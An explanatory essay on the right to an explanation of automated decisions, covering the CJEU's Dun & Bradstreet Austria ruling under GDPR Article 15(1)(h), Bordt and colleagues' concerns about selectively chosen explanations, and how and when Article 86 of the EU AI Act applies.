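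Counterargument does suit disputes, which are often about whether a decision was justified. Bordt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who argues that data protection law requires a justification of automated decisions rather than an account of their heuristics. A bank customer may accept that her postcode caused a refusal and still argue that it was a bad reason. But if the bank has hidden the postcode's role, she won't know to raise it.

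Bordt and colleagues would rather have an outside examiner test the system. The examiner must be able to submit cases and see the decisions even to check that an explanation is consistent with the model. They argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and look directly for problems such as discrimination.

This is convincing for an audit of thousands of decisions, but less so for one customer, who has to decide whether to complain and which fact to dispute before any examiner becomes involved. Where society will not allow the provider any discretion, Bordt and colleagues would require readable models instead of opaque ones. They expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

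### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the Court of Justice of the European Union would eventually have to settle how far the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires explanations. The court answered much of that question in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested instead that her credit was very good.

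Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* cites a 2023 judgment that a credit score is itself such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

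The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The right's main purpose is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

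The Court based this partly on the word "meaningful", which has different senses in the EU's official languages. The Dutch version emphasises usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Spanish importance, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these senses as complementary.

A complex formula alone is therefore not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. A court-appointed expert in Austria had said that CK needed at least her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The Court did not adopt this list. It said that the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told her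 how far different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion fits Miller's view of explanation well, but it still lets the company choose which change to mention, which worried Bordt and colleagues. If more than 100 changes would reverse a refusal, the company can pick the one least likely to provoke a complaint. Disclosing every set of changes that would reverse the decision would prevent this, but the result might be too long to count as concise.

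### Checking the explanation

The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was true. It feared that companies could otherwise give false information, making the right worthless. Its expert had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet also disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court requires a true account but does not grant a general right to the means of checking it. CK can see her personal data and check that they are correct. If the company's real assessment differed from the result it gave her, it must also explain the difference. But she may still have to trust the company's account of how it reached its real assessment.

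A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow this, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

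This procedure gives an independent body the kind of access that Bordt and colleagues recommend, but only to information the company wants to protect. A company that claims no secrecy and offers one convenient counterfactual would not trigger the procedure. The authority could still use its GDPR power to demand any information it needs for its work, but it would first need a reason to suspect the explanation.

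### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a second right to an explanation. The European Commission publishes the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. Its main provisions are:

- **Who can ask:** anyone subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, if they believe that it harms their "health, safety or fundamental rights".
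- **Who must answer:** "the deployer", meaning the organisation that used the system and took the decision "on the basis of the output".
- **Which systems:** the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment and education, but not those under point 2, on critical infrastructure.
- **What the answer must contain:** "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that the AI system played in reaching the decision, and of the decision's "main elements".

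Other laws can restrict the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contains this right, but concluded that it could still be useful. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require software to have made the decision alone, so it could help a job applicant whom a manager rejected after considering an AI system's ranking and other evidence.

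Both rules combine demands for accuracy with demands for intelligibility:

| Rule | Accuracy | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as the Court interprets it | The procedure and principles "actually applied"; which personal data the company used | A "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No express requirement, but the explanation must cover the system's role and the decision's main elements | "Clear" |

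The word "meaningful" appears in both rules. On the Court's reading of the GDPR, it concerns both the value of the information and how easy it is to understand. A persuasive but false explanation would fail the GDPR test, and so would an exact proof that the person could not follow. Article 86 is less explicit about accuracy, though a false account of the system's role would hardly explain it. Neither rule requires a sufficient reason, and "main elements" clearly allows an explanation to be selective. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which would bring the article closer to the Court's reading of the GDPR.

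### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on that date, shortly after the EU had amended it to postpone many of the rules for high-risk systems. The final text of the amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, but it does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

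In practice, Article 86 may help few people before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Under the amended Article 111, when a high-risk system came onto the market or into use before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

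Read literally, these provisions mean that a private employer might never owe an explanation under Article 86 if its recruitment system dates from 2026 and has not changed since. A rejected applicant could argue that legislators did not change the date on which Article 86 starts to apply, and must have meant that date to have some effect. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, the applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR if software alone made the decision.
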